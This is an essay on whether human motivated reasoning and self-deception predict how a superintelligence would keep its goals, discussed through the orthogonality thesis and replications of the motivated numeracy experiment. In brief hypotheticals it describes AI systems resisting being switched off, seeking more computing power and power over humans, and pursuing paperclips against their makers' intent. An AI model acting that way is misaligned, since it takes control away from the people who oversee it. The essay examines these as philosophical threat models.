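# Whether human motivated reasoning predicts how superintelligent systems would treat their goals

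## What is being compared, and why does it matter for the orthogonality thesis?

Motivated reasoning is the habit of favouring support for a conclusion one wants and discounting the evidence against it. Psychologists have studied it for decades, on subjects including gun control, climate change and people's own health. It also comes up in debates about whether a superintelligence, an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, would reason its way out of bad goals or only pursue them more skilfully. Humans are the best-studied generally intelligent agents, and they often use their intelligence to defend what they already want, so some people infer that a superintelligence would do the same. They count this in favour of the orthogonality thesis, the claim in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent could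 combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. Whether the inference works depends on what people are doing when they reason this way, and on how much of it is relevant to the thesis.

### Motivated reasoning, rationalization and self-deception

Benjamin Franklin gives a good example of motivated reasoning in his *Autobiography*. On his first voyage from Boston, the wind dropped off Block Island and the crew fished for cod. Franklin was then avoiding animal food. He agreed with Thomas Tryon, an advocate of the vegetable diet, that catching a fish was a kind of unprovoked murder, since no fish had done, or ever could do, people any injury that justified it. But he had once loved fish, and the cod smelled very good coming out of the pan. He wavered until he remembered seeing smaller fish taken out of the cods' stomachs. If fish ate one another, he thought, he could see no reason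 why people should not eat fish. He ate heartily, and afterwards went back to vegetables only now and then. "So convenient a thing it is to be a reasonable creature", he remarks, since one can always find a reason for what one already means to do.

Franklin's argument doesn't answer Tryon's objection, which was that fish do no harm to people. A cod that eats smaller fish still hasn't harmed anyone. Franklin was skilled enough in argument that he would probably have caught this mistake in an opponent. On the same page, he recalls trapping his employer, Keimer, with Socratic questions so often that Keimer would hardly answer the simplest one without first asking what Franklin meant to infer from it.

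The psychologist Ziva Kunda explains how this happens in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). By motivation she means any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. An accuracy goal is a wish to get the right answer, whatever it may be, and it tends to make people more careful. In a simulated murder trial that she reviews, people who expected to justify their verdict to others were less swayed by the order in which the evidence came. A directional goal is a wish for a particular answer, and on Kunda's account it works largely through memory. People search for beliefs and rules that would support the conclusion they want, which is almost exactly what Franklin describes with "till I recollected". They may then combine what they find into new beliefs that support it further. They keep up an "illusion of objectivity" because they do not notice that they are consulting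 only part of what they know, or that a different wish would have led them to a different part.

However, people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case that they think would persuade a dispassionate observer. Franklin might not have eaten the cod if he had been unable to find a passable argument for it. A student who hopes to do well may remember past successes more readily than failures, but will often accept the unwelcome conclusion anyway if the evidence is strong.

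Some writers hold that all reasoning is motivated, since wanting to be accurate is also a motive. The usual sense, as Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller note in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (2025), covers only cases where a directional goal dominates the goal of accuracy, and that is the sense that matters here. They also point out that researchers still find it hard to tell whether a given bias comes from a motive at all. A coffee drinker who doubts a new study on the harms of coffee may want to go on enjoying her coffee, or she may feel that the study threatens her identity. Or she may simply have read many earlier studies that found no harm, in which case her doubt is convenient but reasonable. Kunda recalls that critics in the 1970s raised this kind of objection to the whole field, arguing that a self-serving conclusion may just be the one that seems most likely given what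 a person already believes.

Rationalization differs from motivated reasoning, though the two often occur together. To rationalize an action or belief is to produce reasons for it that did not bring it about. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes this as rational action in reverse. A rational agent uses beliefs and desires to work out what to do, while a rationalizer acts first and then makes up the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible. Franklin reasoned before he ate, so his case does not quite fit this description. Schwitzgebel and Ellis's account in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (2016) fits him better, because it requires the preference for the conclusion to come first. On their view, whatever produced that preference also skews the search for reasons, but never appears among the reasons found.

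Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two tests for rationalization. The first is whether the person would have been about as confident in the conclusion without these particular reasons, either by finding others or by giving up on justifying it. The second is whether the person would have thought the reasons good enough without the preference for that conclusion. Their example clearly counts as rationalization on both tests. A newspaper seller mistakenly gives Dana a $20 bill instead of a $1 bill in change. As she walks away, she justifies keeping it by deciding that he is a fool, that his papers have been wet lately, and that nearly everyone keeps such money. If any of these reasons had been unavailable, she would have found another, and she would not have accepted any of them as an excuse for a stranger.

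Franklin is a harder case. He had already seen the small fish, and the sight seems not to have changed his mind about eating cod until there was cod in the pan, so without his appetite he would probably not have thought much of the argument. But he reports that he wavered until the argument came to him. If he really would have held out without it, then the argument helped cause him to eat the cod, and the episode is motivated reasoning but not, strictly, a rationalization. His closing joke suggests that he thought his appetite was responsible.

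Self-deception goes further: a person forms or keeps a false belief because they are motivated to, despite evidence they have. Cushman distinguishes telling a story from believing it. Someone who explains that they ate the last cookie to spare everyone else the awkwardness may only be trying to look good, whereas gamblers who rate a horse's chances more highly after betting on it have changed what they believe. Franklin, as he tells it, did not deceive himself, because he believed nothing false about cod, and the small fish really were in their stomachs. He would have deceived himself if his need to answer Tryon's objection to eating fish had led him to believe, against everything he knew, that cod were a menace to sailors.

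### Final goals and Bostrom's thesis

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent pursues because it helps with a final goal. Häggström (2021) calls instrumental goals stepping stones in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. The crew wanted bait in order to catch cod, and presumably wanted the cod for the sake of eating. Instrumental goals ought to change whenever the agent learns something relevant. For example, if the cod won't take one bait, the crew should try another. It is much less obvious what could count as a reason to change a final goal.

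Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only about final goals. He describes the two as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". In principle, then, an agent could have "more or less any final goal", however intelligent or unintelligent it was. A highly intelligent AI could, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or only about calculating further digits of pi. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, as humans do, but a designed mind need not care about any of them.

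The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely or easy to build.

The orthogonality thesis depends heavily on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word for instrumental reasoning, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids "rationality" because some philosophers take it to include more, such as having sensible ends. To illustrate the difference, he uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way unless they fall on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit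 thought the preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but observes that the man could still have "impeccable instrumental rationality", for example by planning ahead perfectly to have his operations on Tuesdays.

Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if there are objective moral facts that would move anyone who fully grasped them to act on them. An agent could be very good at prediction and planning but lack whatever further faculty it takes to grasp those facts.

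### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Superintelligence seems to be a wider notion than this. Bostrom's later book defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest (quoted in Müller and Cannon, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, 2021). Those domains presumably include thinking about what is worth doing. Müller and Cannon argue that the standard case for AI as a threat to human existence switches between the wide notion and the narrow one. In their reconstruction, the case has two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

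"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" argues that the usual case for existential risk from AI relies on two different senses of "intelligence". The first premise is that AI would escape human control because it would have general intelligence, the kind humans have, at a higher level. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any goal can go with any level of instrumental intelligence, which is skill in pursuing a goal the agent does not question. The paper grants each premise in its own sense, but argues that the conclusion does not follow from them because "intelligence" means something different in each.

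If both premises are read as being about general intelligence, it becomes doubtful that an intellect far beyond the human one could have just any goal. Humans, the only clear example of general intelligence that Müller and Cannon have, can reflect on their goals. Someone whose upbringing had left them with the goal of counting sand could ask whether it was worth doing, and stop. A far greater intellect should be able to do the same. Treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence doesn't help, because the orthogonality thesis would then be true only of that part.

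Reading both premises as claims about instrumental intelligence raises a different problem. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human, but they endanger nobody because they have no conception of anything beyond the board. Müller and Cannon discuss a scenario of Stephen Omohundro's in which a chess program becomes dangerous by realising that it could win more reliably with more computing power, a secure supply of electricity and perhaps no humans around. To realise this, it would have to think beyond the game. They also imagine a hugely improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. On the standard picture, it can work out that it will not win if someone turns it off, but it cannot arrive at the thought that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary because they see no reason why a system that can think beyond the game could not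 also ask whether winning matters.

Müller and Cannon compare the two sorts of intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. The comparison is helpful but may partly count against them, since the general is still trying to win the war. Häggström replies along these lines that an agent reflecting on its goals has only its present goals to judge them by. Müller and Cannon conclude only that nobody has yet given a sound version of the argument, and they allow that they may have made a mistake.

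Müller and Cannon use humans as evidence against anyone who might suggest that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, never would, or never revise them when they do. They answer that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This is true, but a reply to them can also draw on evidence about humans.

### The human test case

The reply uses the idea of an evolved drive, an inherited motivation such as hunger, status-seeking or care for kin. It runs:

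1. Humans are generally intelligent.
2. Human intelligence often serves evolved drives instead of judging them.
3. So general intelligence need not free an agent from its goals.

The conclusion follows easily, mostly because it is weak. If there is one species whose members can reason about anything and still spend much of that reasoning on food, rank and their children's prospects, then general intelligence does not guarantee release from such goals. Müller and Cannon's observation does not contradict this. People often reason on behalf of their drives and sometimes overrule them, and Franklin did both, since Tryon's argument had kept him from eating fish until that day. The test case shows that being able to reflect on one's goals does not amount to giving them up. The three lines above do not settle which of the two habits would prevail in a much stronger reasoner.

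The word "serves" is ambiguous, though. A hungry sailor who works out where the cod are and what bait they will take is using his intelligence to satisfy his hunger, and every belief he uses may be true. Franklin also used his intelligence to satisfy his hunger, but he did it by accepting a bad argument too easily. Unlike the sailor, he needed to justify his appetite because it conflicted with a principle he held.

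The comparison mixes up two predictions about a superintelligence. Goal retention means keeping one's final goals as one's reasoning improves. Belief distortion means holding beliefs that the evidence does not support because they suit one's goals or feelings. An AI that wants paperclips might keep making them while knowing that nobody else wants so many and that its makers intended something different. It would show goal retention without belief distortion. Another AI might show both by continuing to make paperclips and persuading itself, against the evidence, that humanity wants them.

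Belief distortion can also help an agent lose a goal, as arguably happened to Franklin off Block Island, where a poor argument helped him give up a resolution he had held on moral grounds. Whether he kept his final goals depends on whether they included not killing harmless creatures or only the pleasure of eating. Bostrom remarks that people often let their goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what their goals are. So anyone who offers a case like Franklin's as evidence of goal retention has already decided which of his wants to count as his goals. Cushman cites an experiment that raises a similar difficulty. The experimenters tricked people into thinking they had subliminally chosen between holidays in Greece and Thailand, and those who believed they had picked Greece came to like it more. A taste in holidays is hardly a final goal, but rationalization changed it instead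 of protecting it.

Of the two predictions, only the one about goal retention bears on the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom claims that great intelligence and a strange goal can occur together, not that they would stay together. But if every strange goal dissolved as the agent's reasoning improved, the most intelligent agents would have no lasting strange goals, so such goals must be able to survive good reasoning. The thesis doesn't require the agent to hold false beliefs. Parfit's man, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, can know that it will hurt as much as on any other day. Motivated reasoning, by contrast, is a flaw in the skill that Bostrom calls intelligence. A gambler who overrates a horse because he has backed it predicts less accurately as a result, and will plan worse too.

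This makes human rationalization rather awkward evidence for the thesis. If people keep their drives by reasoning badly, better reasoners might not keep theirs, which would count against the thesis. Suppose Franklin could eat the cod only because he misjudged the strength of an argument. A better reasoner in his place might have stuck to vegetables. The human cases that most help the thesis involve no misjudgement. Häggström suggests that one of the nearest human approximations to a single-minded machine is the heroin addict who robs his old mother to pay for the next dose. The addict can do this without believing anything false about what he is doing.

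Someone could have told Franklin that what cod eat had no bearing on Tryon's objection, and he would have had to find another argument or not eat the fish. The man who does not mind pain on Tuesdays has made no comparable mistake that someone could point out, at least in his predictions or plans.

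## Are people who reason better more biased toward what they want to believe?

Good reasoners might do less motivated reasoning, because it is a flaw in reasoning, or more, because it takes some skill to find a passable argument for the conclusion one wants. A practised arguer like Franklin should manage that more often than most people. If bias shrinks as ability grows, human bias is a poor guide to what a superintelligence would believe, but if it grows or stays the same, it can't easily be dismissed as a weakness that a cleverer mind would outgrow.

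People who think that bias grows usually cite an experiment about skin cream and handguns.

### The motivated numeracy experiment

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave 1,111 American adults a small table of figures and asked what it showed. They also scored each person from zero to nine on numeracy, meaning skill with numbers together with a habit of thinking them through. The average was 3.7.

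Some participants read about a trial of a new cream for skin rashes. One group of patients had used the cream and another had not, and after two weeks the experimenters counted how many in each group had got better or worse. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, used the same figures in a later study:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
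|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Patients did worse with the cream than without it. Of the 298 who used it, 74.8% got better (223 patients), compared with 83.6% of the 128 who didn't use it (107 patients). The raw counts can make the cream look effective, because far more of its users got better than got worse (223 against 75), and more patients got better with it than without it (223 against 107). But the first comparison leaves out the patients who went without the cream, and the second doesn't account for the cream group being more than twice as large.

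Kahan and colleagues picked numbers for which both shortcuts give the wrong answer. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the cream helped but seemed to do harm. Two more versions concerned a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public, and their table showed how many cities with and without a ban had seen crime go up or down. Each participant saw only one of the four versions.

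Swapping the headings changes who likes the answer, but not the calculation. Suppose the table puts 223 cities with a ban under "increase in crime" and 75 under "decrease in crime". At a glance, this suggests that the ban made crime worse. A conservative Republican will probably like this answer and may stop there, although crime rose in a smaller share of cities with a ban (74.8%) than without one (83.6%). A liberal Democrat has more reason to look again. If the headings are swapped, the Democrat likes the first impression and the Republican has more reason to check it.

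Kahan and colleagues predicted that numerate people would disagree more about such evidence than other people do. If people disagreed because they didn't understand the evidence, numerate people should disagree less. An ordinary citizen's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, but she can lose her friends' trust by disagreeing with them about it. This gives her a motive to read the evidence as her own side does, and being good with numbers makes her better able to do so. Kahan and colleagues call this "identity-protective cognition" and think it can be rational for the individual, though bad for the country.

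Most participants (59%) got the task wrong. In the skin-cream version, numeracy helped mainly at the top of the scale: 48% of the more numerate half answered correctly, compared with 75% of the most numerate tenth. In the handgun-ban version, only 57% of that top tenth answered correctly.

To measure bias, Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how often the table would be read correctly by partisans who would welcome the correct answer and by those who would not. The gap between the two groups was 25 percentage points (±10) at a numeracy score of three and 45 points (±14) at a score of seven, so it was 20 points (±16) wider among the more numerate. When the table was about skin cream, the parties did not differ meaningfully at either score.

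The wider gap came from the welcome answers. The model gives these estimates of how much more often the highly numerate would read the handgun table correctly than the less numerate, in percentage points:

| | Correct answer welcome | Correct answer unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |
| Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |

Kahan and colleagues explain this by selective effort. Highly numerate people worked through the proportions when they disliked their first impression and accepted it when they liked it. Less numerate people may have wanted to do the same, but they couldn't find the welcome answer when it required a calculation.

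This result is narrower than the claim that clever people are better at fooling themselves. Numerate people did not do worse than less numerate people of the same politics in any of the four estimates. Their extra skill made them more accurate on one side of the question and had no clear effect on the other, which widened the gap between the two parties. The margins are also wide enough that an advantage of 11 points, give or take 20, is compatible with no benefit or with one as large as those in the other column. Kahan and colleagues report the regression behind these estimates in a working-paper version. The term for numeracy and politics combining differently in the two handgun versions has a z-score of 2.17, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

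This may not be motivated reasoning at all. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), a philosophical critique, reconstructs the process that Kahan proposes and concludes that it contains plenty of motivation to reason but no motivated reasoning. In the handgun case, for example, a numerate Democrat who dislikes her first impression calculates the proportions correctly and believes the result. Her politics affected whether she did the calculation, but the calculation itself was sound. Still, someone who checks only unwelcome results will end up with too many welcome beliefs, even if she never makes a mistake in checking. Selective checking is therefore enough to distort beliefs, and belief distortion is the prediction about a superintelligence that this research bears on.

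### Replications

Ballarini and Sloman were among the first to try to repeat the result, and reported that they had failed to do so while testing a method for reducing bias. A guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's own research project, discussed whether their study was a convincing replication. According to Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, one independent team had replicated the finding, in Australia, while six studies had failed to and three had mixed results.

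Yu and Opfer count *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) among the mixed results and describe its findings as inconsistent. This large study directly repeated the original, using an analysis plan registered in advance so that the researchers could not adjust it to suit the data.

In *Motivated reasoning when assessing the effects of refugee intake*, Lind, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) asked 1,015 adults in Sweden to read a table on whether taking in refugees raised or lowered crime. They compared people who thought of themselves as mainly nationally oriented with those who thought of themselves as mainly globally oriented. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) report in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* that 69.3% of participants in the 2022 study found the correct answer when it suited their outlook, compared with 50.5%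 when it didn't. But Lind and colleagues did not find that numerate people were more biased. In an article from Linköping University (2019), Lind says the results suggest an intuitive process rather than a conscious effort to make the information fit a worldview.

Defenders of the original study replied that most such failures relied on small samples of people who were easy to recruit. The original used a sample meant to resemble the whole American public, and people who volunteer for online studies may not have typical political loyalties. To meet this objection, Stagnaro and colleagues used a probability sample, in which researchers select people at random from the population, and confirmed with one of the original experimenters that it was representative enough. They had 2,355 participants, about twice as many as Kahan and colleagues, and used the same numbers in the table. Each participant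 answered a question about one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, a much smaller bias than in the original study. More numerate participants were more accurate, and numeracy helped almost equally with unwelcome answers (an estimated benefit of 0.110) and welcome ones (0.111). If Kahan and colleagues were right, the benefit for unwelcome answers should have been close to zero.

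The results for gun control, the issue in the original experiment, leaned the other way. A welcome answer raised accuracy by about 19 points among less numerate participants, but by only about 2 among the more numerate. That would mean bias falls with ability, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The results for taxes came closest to the original pattern, but were not significant either. Two weak results in opposite directions look more like noise than evidence that bias depends on the issue.

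Stagnaro and colleagues estimate the overall effect of numeracy at 0.111, but the confidence interval they print runs from 0.035 to 0.077 and does not contain that estimate. At least one of these numbers must be a misprint. The misprint doesn't affect the comparison between 0.110 and 0.111, but it makes it harder to say how large a difference the study could have missed.

In the earlier studies, each person usually saw only one version of the political table, so researchers could measure bias only by comparing groups. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024) measured each person's bias by giving every participant two fictional studies about stricter rules on carbon dioxide emissions. The rules lowered emissions in one study and raised them in the other, so someone who reads both correctly gives opposite answers. Someone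 who says both times that the rules worked has a bias in favour of the rules.

They could also distinguish bias toward existing views from consistent misreading. The directional score measures which way a person's answers lean, so if it correlates with people's attitudes to the rules, they are interpreting the figures in line with what they already think. The absolute score measures only the extent to which a person gives the same answer to both studies, whichever answer it is. Someone who misreads tables in the same way every time will have a high absolute score even if they have no opinion about emissions.

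In two British samples, of 556 and 1,198 people, the directional score followed people's attitudes about equally at all levels of numeracy. Numerate people had lower absolute scores, meaning they were better at noticing that the two studies disagreed. This fits Stagnaro and colleagues' finding that skill with numbers made people more accurate without removing their bias toward the answer that suited them.

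However, failing to find an effect of numeracy doesn't show that there is none. For their first study, Hutmacher and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data favour the hypothesis that numeracy changes the bias over the hypothesis that it doesn't, or the reverse. The results were inconclusive, so that study leaves open whether the bias stays the same as numeracy increases or rises or falls by a modest amount.

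### The prior-belief objection

All these experiments assume that partisans who misread the table do so because of what they want to believe. But Democrats and Republicans also have different beliefs about guns before they see any table, and they may simply be relying on those, as Kunda's critics would have said. The objection is especially strong here because Stagnaro and colleagues suggest that it might explain the original finding: numerate people may rely more on their prior beliefs, and so look more loyal to their party than they are.

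Participants in these experiments have to say what the table shows, not whether banning handguns really reduces crime, so someone who is sure that bans work can still see that a fictional study found otherwise. But prior beliefs can reasonably affect how people read the table if they don't fully trust their own arithmetic.

Suppose Ann thinks it 80% likely that a study of a handgun ban would find less crime, and she knows that she reads tables like this one correctly three times in four. She works through the figures and concludes that crime went up. The probability that the table shows an increase and she read it correctly is 0.2 × 0.75, or 0.15. The probability that it shows a decrease and she misread it is 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.20. Ann should therefore think there is a 57% chance (0.20 / 0.35) that she has made a mistake, and if she has to choose, she should answer that crime went down. An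 experimenter would count her as a motivated reasoner, even if she doesn't care about guns.

If Ann got 95% of such tables right, the same calculation would give 0.19 against 0.04, and she should trust her reading. So if prior beliefs were the only cause of the apparent bias, and good and bad reasoners held the same ones, the bias should shrink as ability rises. But good reasoners may also hold firmer expectations, perhaps because they have read more about the subject. If Ann were 95% sure that the study would find less crime, she should be exactly undecided, even though she reads 95% of tables correctly. Reasonable use of prior beliefs could therefore produce an apparent bias that falls, stays level or rises with ability, depending on how confidence varies with skill.

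People read tables this way even when they have no political motive. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,500 Americans the usual kind of table about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. They also asked whether a dry cough was more common in COVID-19 patients than in people with seasonal flu, a question they expected to be politically neutral. Half of those who got this question saw figures showing that it was, and half saw figures showing that it was not. Across both versions, 86% of participants said that it was. They seem to have answered from what they had heard about the disease.

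On the political questions, Maguire and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans, though they had predicted one, and no sign that numeracy made anyone more partisan. They concluded that people had relied on prior beliefs instead of working through the figures, and that a lack of reasoning was a more likely cause of the political divide over COVID-19 than motivated reasoning.

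Maguire and colleagues quote Kahan's reply that a person who wants to agree with her side will form prior beliefs that fit it, and will then read new evidence to fit it too. Her prior beliefs will seem to distort her reading, when her wish to agree shapes both. If this is right, researchers who statistically control for prior beliefs will remove part of the motivation they are trying to measure. Researchers who don't control for them may count ordinary differences of opinion as motivation.

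When Stagnaro and colleagues took account of what participants already believed about the topic, the advantage of a politically welcome answer fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Prior beliefs made a separate difference of about 6 points. Politics therefore had an effect that their measure of prior belief could not explain, but we can't be certain that this effect comes from what participants wanted to believe, since a short questionnaire captures only part of what someone believes about immigration or the police. Numeracy did not change the effect of politics or of prior beliefs.

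Yu and Opfer got a different result on this last point. They asked 496 of their 1,000 American participants how they thought gun control affected crime, then gave them a table about gun control. Numerate people were no more biased than others when Yu and Opfer sorted participants by party and ideology, but were more biased when they sorted them by their earlier answers. This is what one would expect if the numerate people in Kahan and colleagues' study were relying on their prior beliefs. But Yu and Opfer recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and registered their plan only after analysing 429 of the 1,000 cases. The larger and more representative study by Stagnaro and colleagues found no such pattern, and probably deserves more weight.

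A better way to separate wishes from prior beliefs is to change the wishes experimentally. If experimenters raise political motivation in a randomly chosen half of their participants, the two halves should start with much the same prior beliefs, so any difference between them must come from the motivation. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook (2021), in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, report two experiments on human-caused climate change in which they increased participants' political motivation. People who relied more on intuition became more polarized, but the better reasoners did not, which is the opposite of what motivated numeracy predicts.

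Researchers can also make the table easier to interpret. Gustafsson and colleagues gave British participants a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased support for Islamic extremism. As usual, people did better when the answer suited their ideology. When the researchers showed them the table again, explaining how to calculate the proportions reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially.

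This could be evidence that people had fallen back on their beliefs because the calculation was too much trouble. It also fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, since a passable case for the wrong answer is harder to make when the percentages are in the table. Both explanations give some reason to expect less bias from people who find the calculation easy. Studies of numeracy mostly haven't found this, perhaps because people who can do a calculation don't always bother to do it.

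### Myside bias and intelligence

Numeracy is only one part of reasoning. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed research on myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence, come up with evidence and test hypotheses in ways that favour one's existing opinions. They found that the size of this bias has very little relation to intelligence.

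Myside bias is broader than motivated reasoning because people can favour their own opinions without wanting them to be true, so the prior-belief objection applies to this research too. The research still supports the view that bias stays roughly the same as ability rises.

Kahan and colleagues take a similar view of what might reduce bias. They think some people may have a habit of mind that protects them from politically motivated reasoning, but that few do, and that this habit is distinct from numeracy, scientific knowledge and the tendency to check one's first impressions. Kahan and colleagues believe that bias grows with ability, while Stanovich and colleagues believe the two are almost unrelated, but neither group expects people to become fair-minded just by becoming better at reasoning.

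### Whether bias rises, stays level or falls

The claim that better reasoners are more biased has not held up well. It depends heavily on one experiment whose key result was barely statistically significant. Most later attempts to replicate that experiment have failed, including the one that best addressed the objections of the claim's defenders. The claim could still be true for some issues or some groups, and the Australian replication counts in its favour.

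The opposite claim, that bias falls with ability, has even less direct support. McPhetres and colleagues found some evidence for it. Stagnaro and colleagues' results on gun control pointed the same way, but they were not significant, and the pattern did not extend to the other four issues. On present evidence, bias most likely stays about level. One can be fairly confident that being good with numbers does not make people immune to bias, but less confident that it makes no difference. Detecting a change in bias requires comparing one gap with another, which takes far more participants than measuring a single gap. Most of these studies also use nearly the same table, and their best reasoners are ordinary adults who do well on a short arithmetic test, so extrapolating beyond the human range needs a separate argument.

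People who reason better can also hold more accurate beliefs while being just as biased as everyone else. In the study by Stagnaro and colleagues, numerate people were more likely than others to read a table correctly when it supported an unwelcome conclusion. They still did better when the conclusion was welcome, by about the same margin as everyone else. Among humans, then, more ability brought people closer to the truth without making them impartial. This gives little support to the idea that intelligence mainly serves to defend what people want to believe.

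The experiments also measure only what people believe about facts, and nobody in them had to question or give up a final goal. Kahan thinks the goal behind the bias is to keep the trust of one's friends. A partisan could keep that goal and still read every table correctly, though she might sometimes have to keep quiet about what she found. A Democrat who works out that crime rose after a handgun ban has less reason to support bans, but she may still want to reduce crime just as much and look for another way to do it.

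## Did self-deception evolve to protect reputation?

According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, the biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. For example, a partisan might correctly read a table of data that contradicts her side's view of handgun bans. If her friends then ask what she thinks of the bans, she has to lie or risk losing their trust. If she had misread the table, she could have sincerely given them an answer they liked. If Trivers is right, human self-deception is an adaptation to living among people who watch for lies. A superintelligence might not live under those conditions, in which case the human habit would be a poor guide to what it would believe.

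### How believing a lie could help

Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel developed the idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). Lying can benefit the liar but harms the people who believe the lie, so they have good reason to watch for signs of lying. Liars give such signs partly because, as the economist Alice Soldà explains, they have to keep both the real story and the invented one in mind. Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves* reports that this effort makes people who haven't rehearsed blink and fidget less, use fewer hand gestures, pause for longer and speak in a higher voice. Listeners who notice may stop believing the liar, or punish them.

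Someone who believes the falsehood avoids most of these problems. She has only one story to remember and no reason to be nervous. If the truth comes out, people will probably blame her less, because she seems to have made an honest mistake. Von Hippel and Trivers add that people who overrate themselves show more confidence than they should, which brings social advantages even when they aren't telling any particular lie.

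One older explanation of why people think too well of themselves is that it makes them feel good, and another is that it motivates them to try harder. Scientific American objects that feeling good doesn't by itself help anyone survive or have children, and that evolution could have made people more motivated without also making them wrong about themselves. The second objection is rather hasty, since evolution may not have had a way to raise motivation without affecting beliefs.

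The psychologist Albert Bandura raises a different problem in *Self-deception* (2011). He argues that nobody can convince herself of something she knows is false, and he doesn't think that biased handling of evidence shows that anyone does. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that the mind is divided, so a person may, for example, keep the truth in unconscious memory while consciously believing the falsehood. But the social account doesn't really depend on this, because a speaker who has avoided learning the truth will sound just as sincere as one who keeps it out of her conscious mind.

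The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber also trace motivated reasoning to social life. In their argumentative theory, reasoning evolved so that people could persuade others with arguments and judge the arguments they heard. Someone making a case has little use for points against it and can leave those to her opponent. In *Popular press account of social benefits of motivated reasoning* (2014), Peter Wildeford links to a blog post that calls this "The Not Quite As Depressing Psychological Theory That Explains Washington". The theory is less depressing because people who argue one-sidedly can still reach good conclusions together if they listen to each other.

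According to Trivers, a false belief is useful because it makes the speaker convincing. In Mercier and Sperber's theory, people persuade others with arguments, and a false belief may just be a side effect of thinking mostly about one's own side. Mercier doubts that overconfidence benefits people in the long run. He also told Scientific American that the concept of self-deception is misleading because no part of a person deliberately fools another part.

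### Overconfidence before an interview

Trivers, von Hippel and a colleague ran what Scientific American calls the first direct test of the idea. They asked 306 people online to write a persuasive speech about a fictional man named Mark, and offered a bonus for effective speeches. Some participants had to make him likable, some had to make him unlikable, and the rest could describe him however they saw him. Participants learned about Mark from a series of short videos, which they could stop watching at any break. Some first saw him recycle and return a wallet, and finally saw him punch a friend. Others saw his bad behaviour first.

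People who had to make Mark likable stopped watching sooner if they saw his good deeds first. They came to like him more, and other participants found their speeches more convincing. People who had to make him unlikable showed the opposite pattern. However, someone who has seen little except Mark's good deeds has better material for a speech in his favour, whether or not she likes him. It's also unclear whether she has deceived herself, since she saw little of the evidence against him.

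Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) avoided both problems in *Deception and self-deception*. They gave 288 people in Munich an intelligence test and put them in anonymous groups of four. They then told half the people, called contestants, that they could earn €15 by persuading other participants in short face-to-face meetings that they had done well on the test. The other half did not yet know about this.

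Before any meetings took place, everyone privately stated the probability that they had come in the top two of their group. They had a better chance of winning a €3 prize if they answered honestly, and the instructions stressed that nobody else in the experiment would see their answer. Schwardmann and van der Weele later repeated this part with another 400 people. The average answers were:

| | Not expecting to persuade | Expecting to persuade | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
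|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 57.8% | 62.0% | 4.2 points (0.01 to 8.39) |
| Follow-up | 54.4% | 60.8% | 6.4 points (1.79 to 10.87) |

An accurate average would be 50%, because two of every four people finish in the top two. Participants were overconfident on average, and those who expected to persuade someone were more so. The main experiment's result is not statistically significant without one unusually modest participant, who put their chances at 5%. The follow-up is stronger evidence for the effect. In it, Schwardmann and van der Weele also looked for other motives, such as wanting to feel less guilty about lying or to seem consistent to the experimenter, and found no evidence of them.

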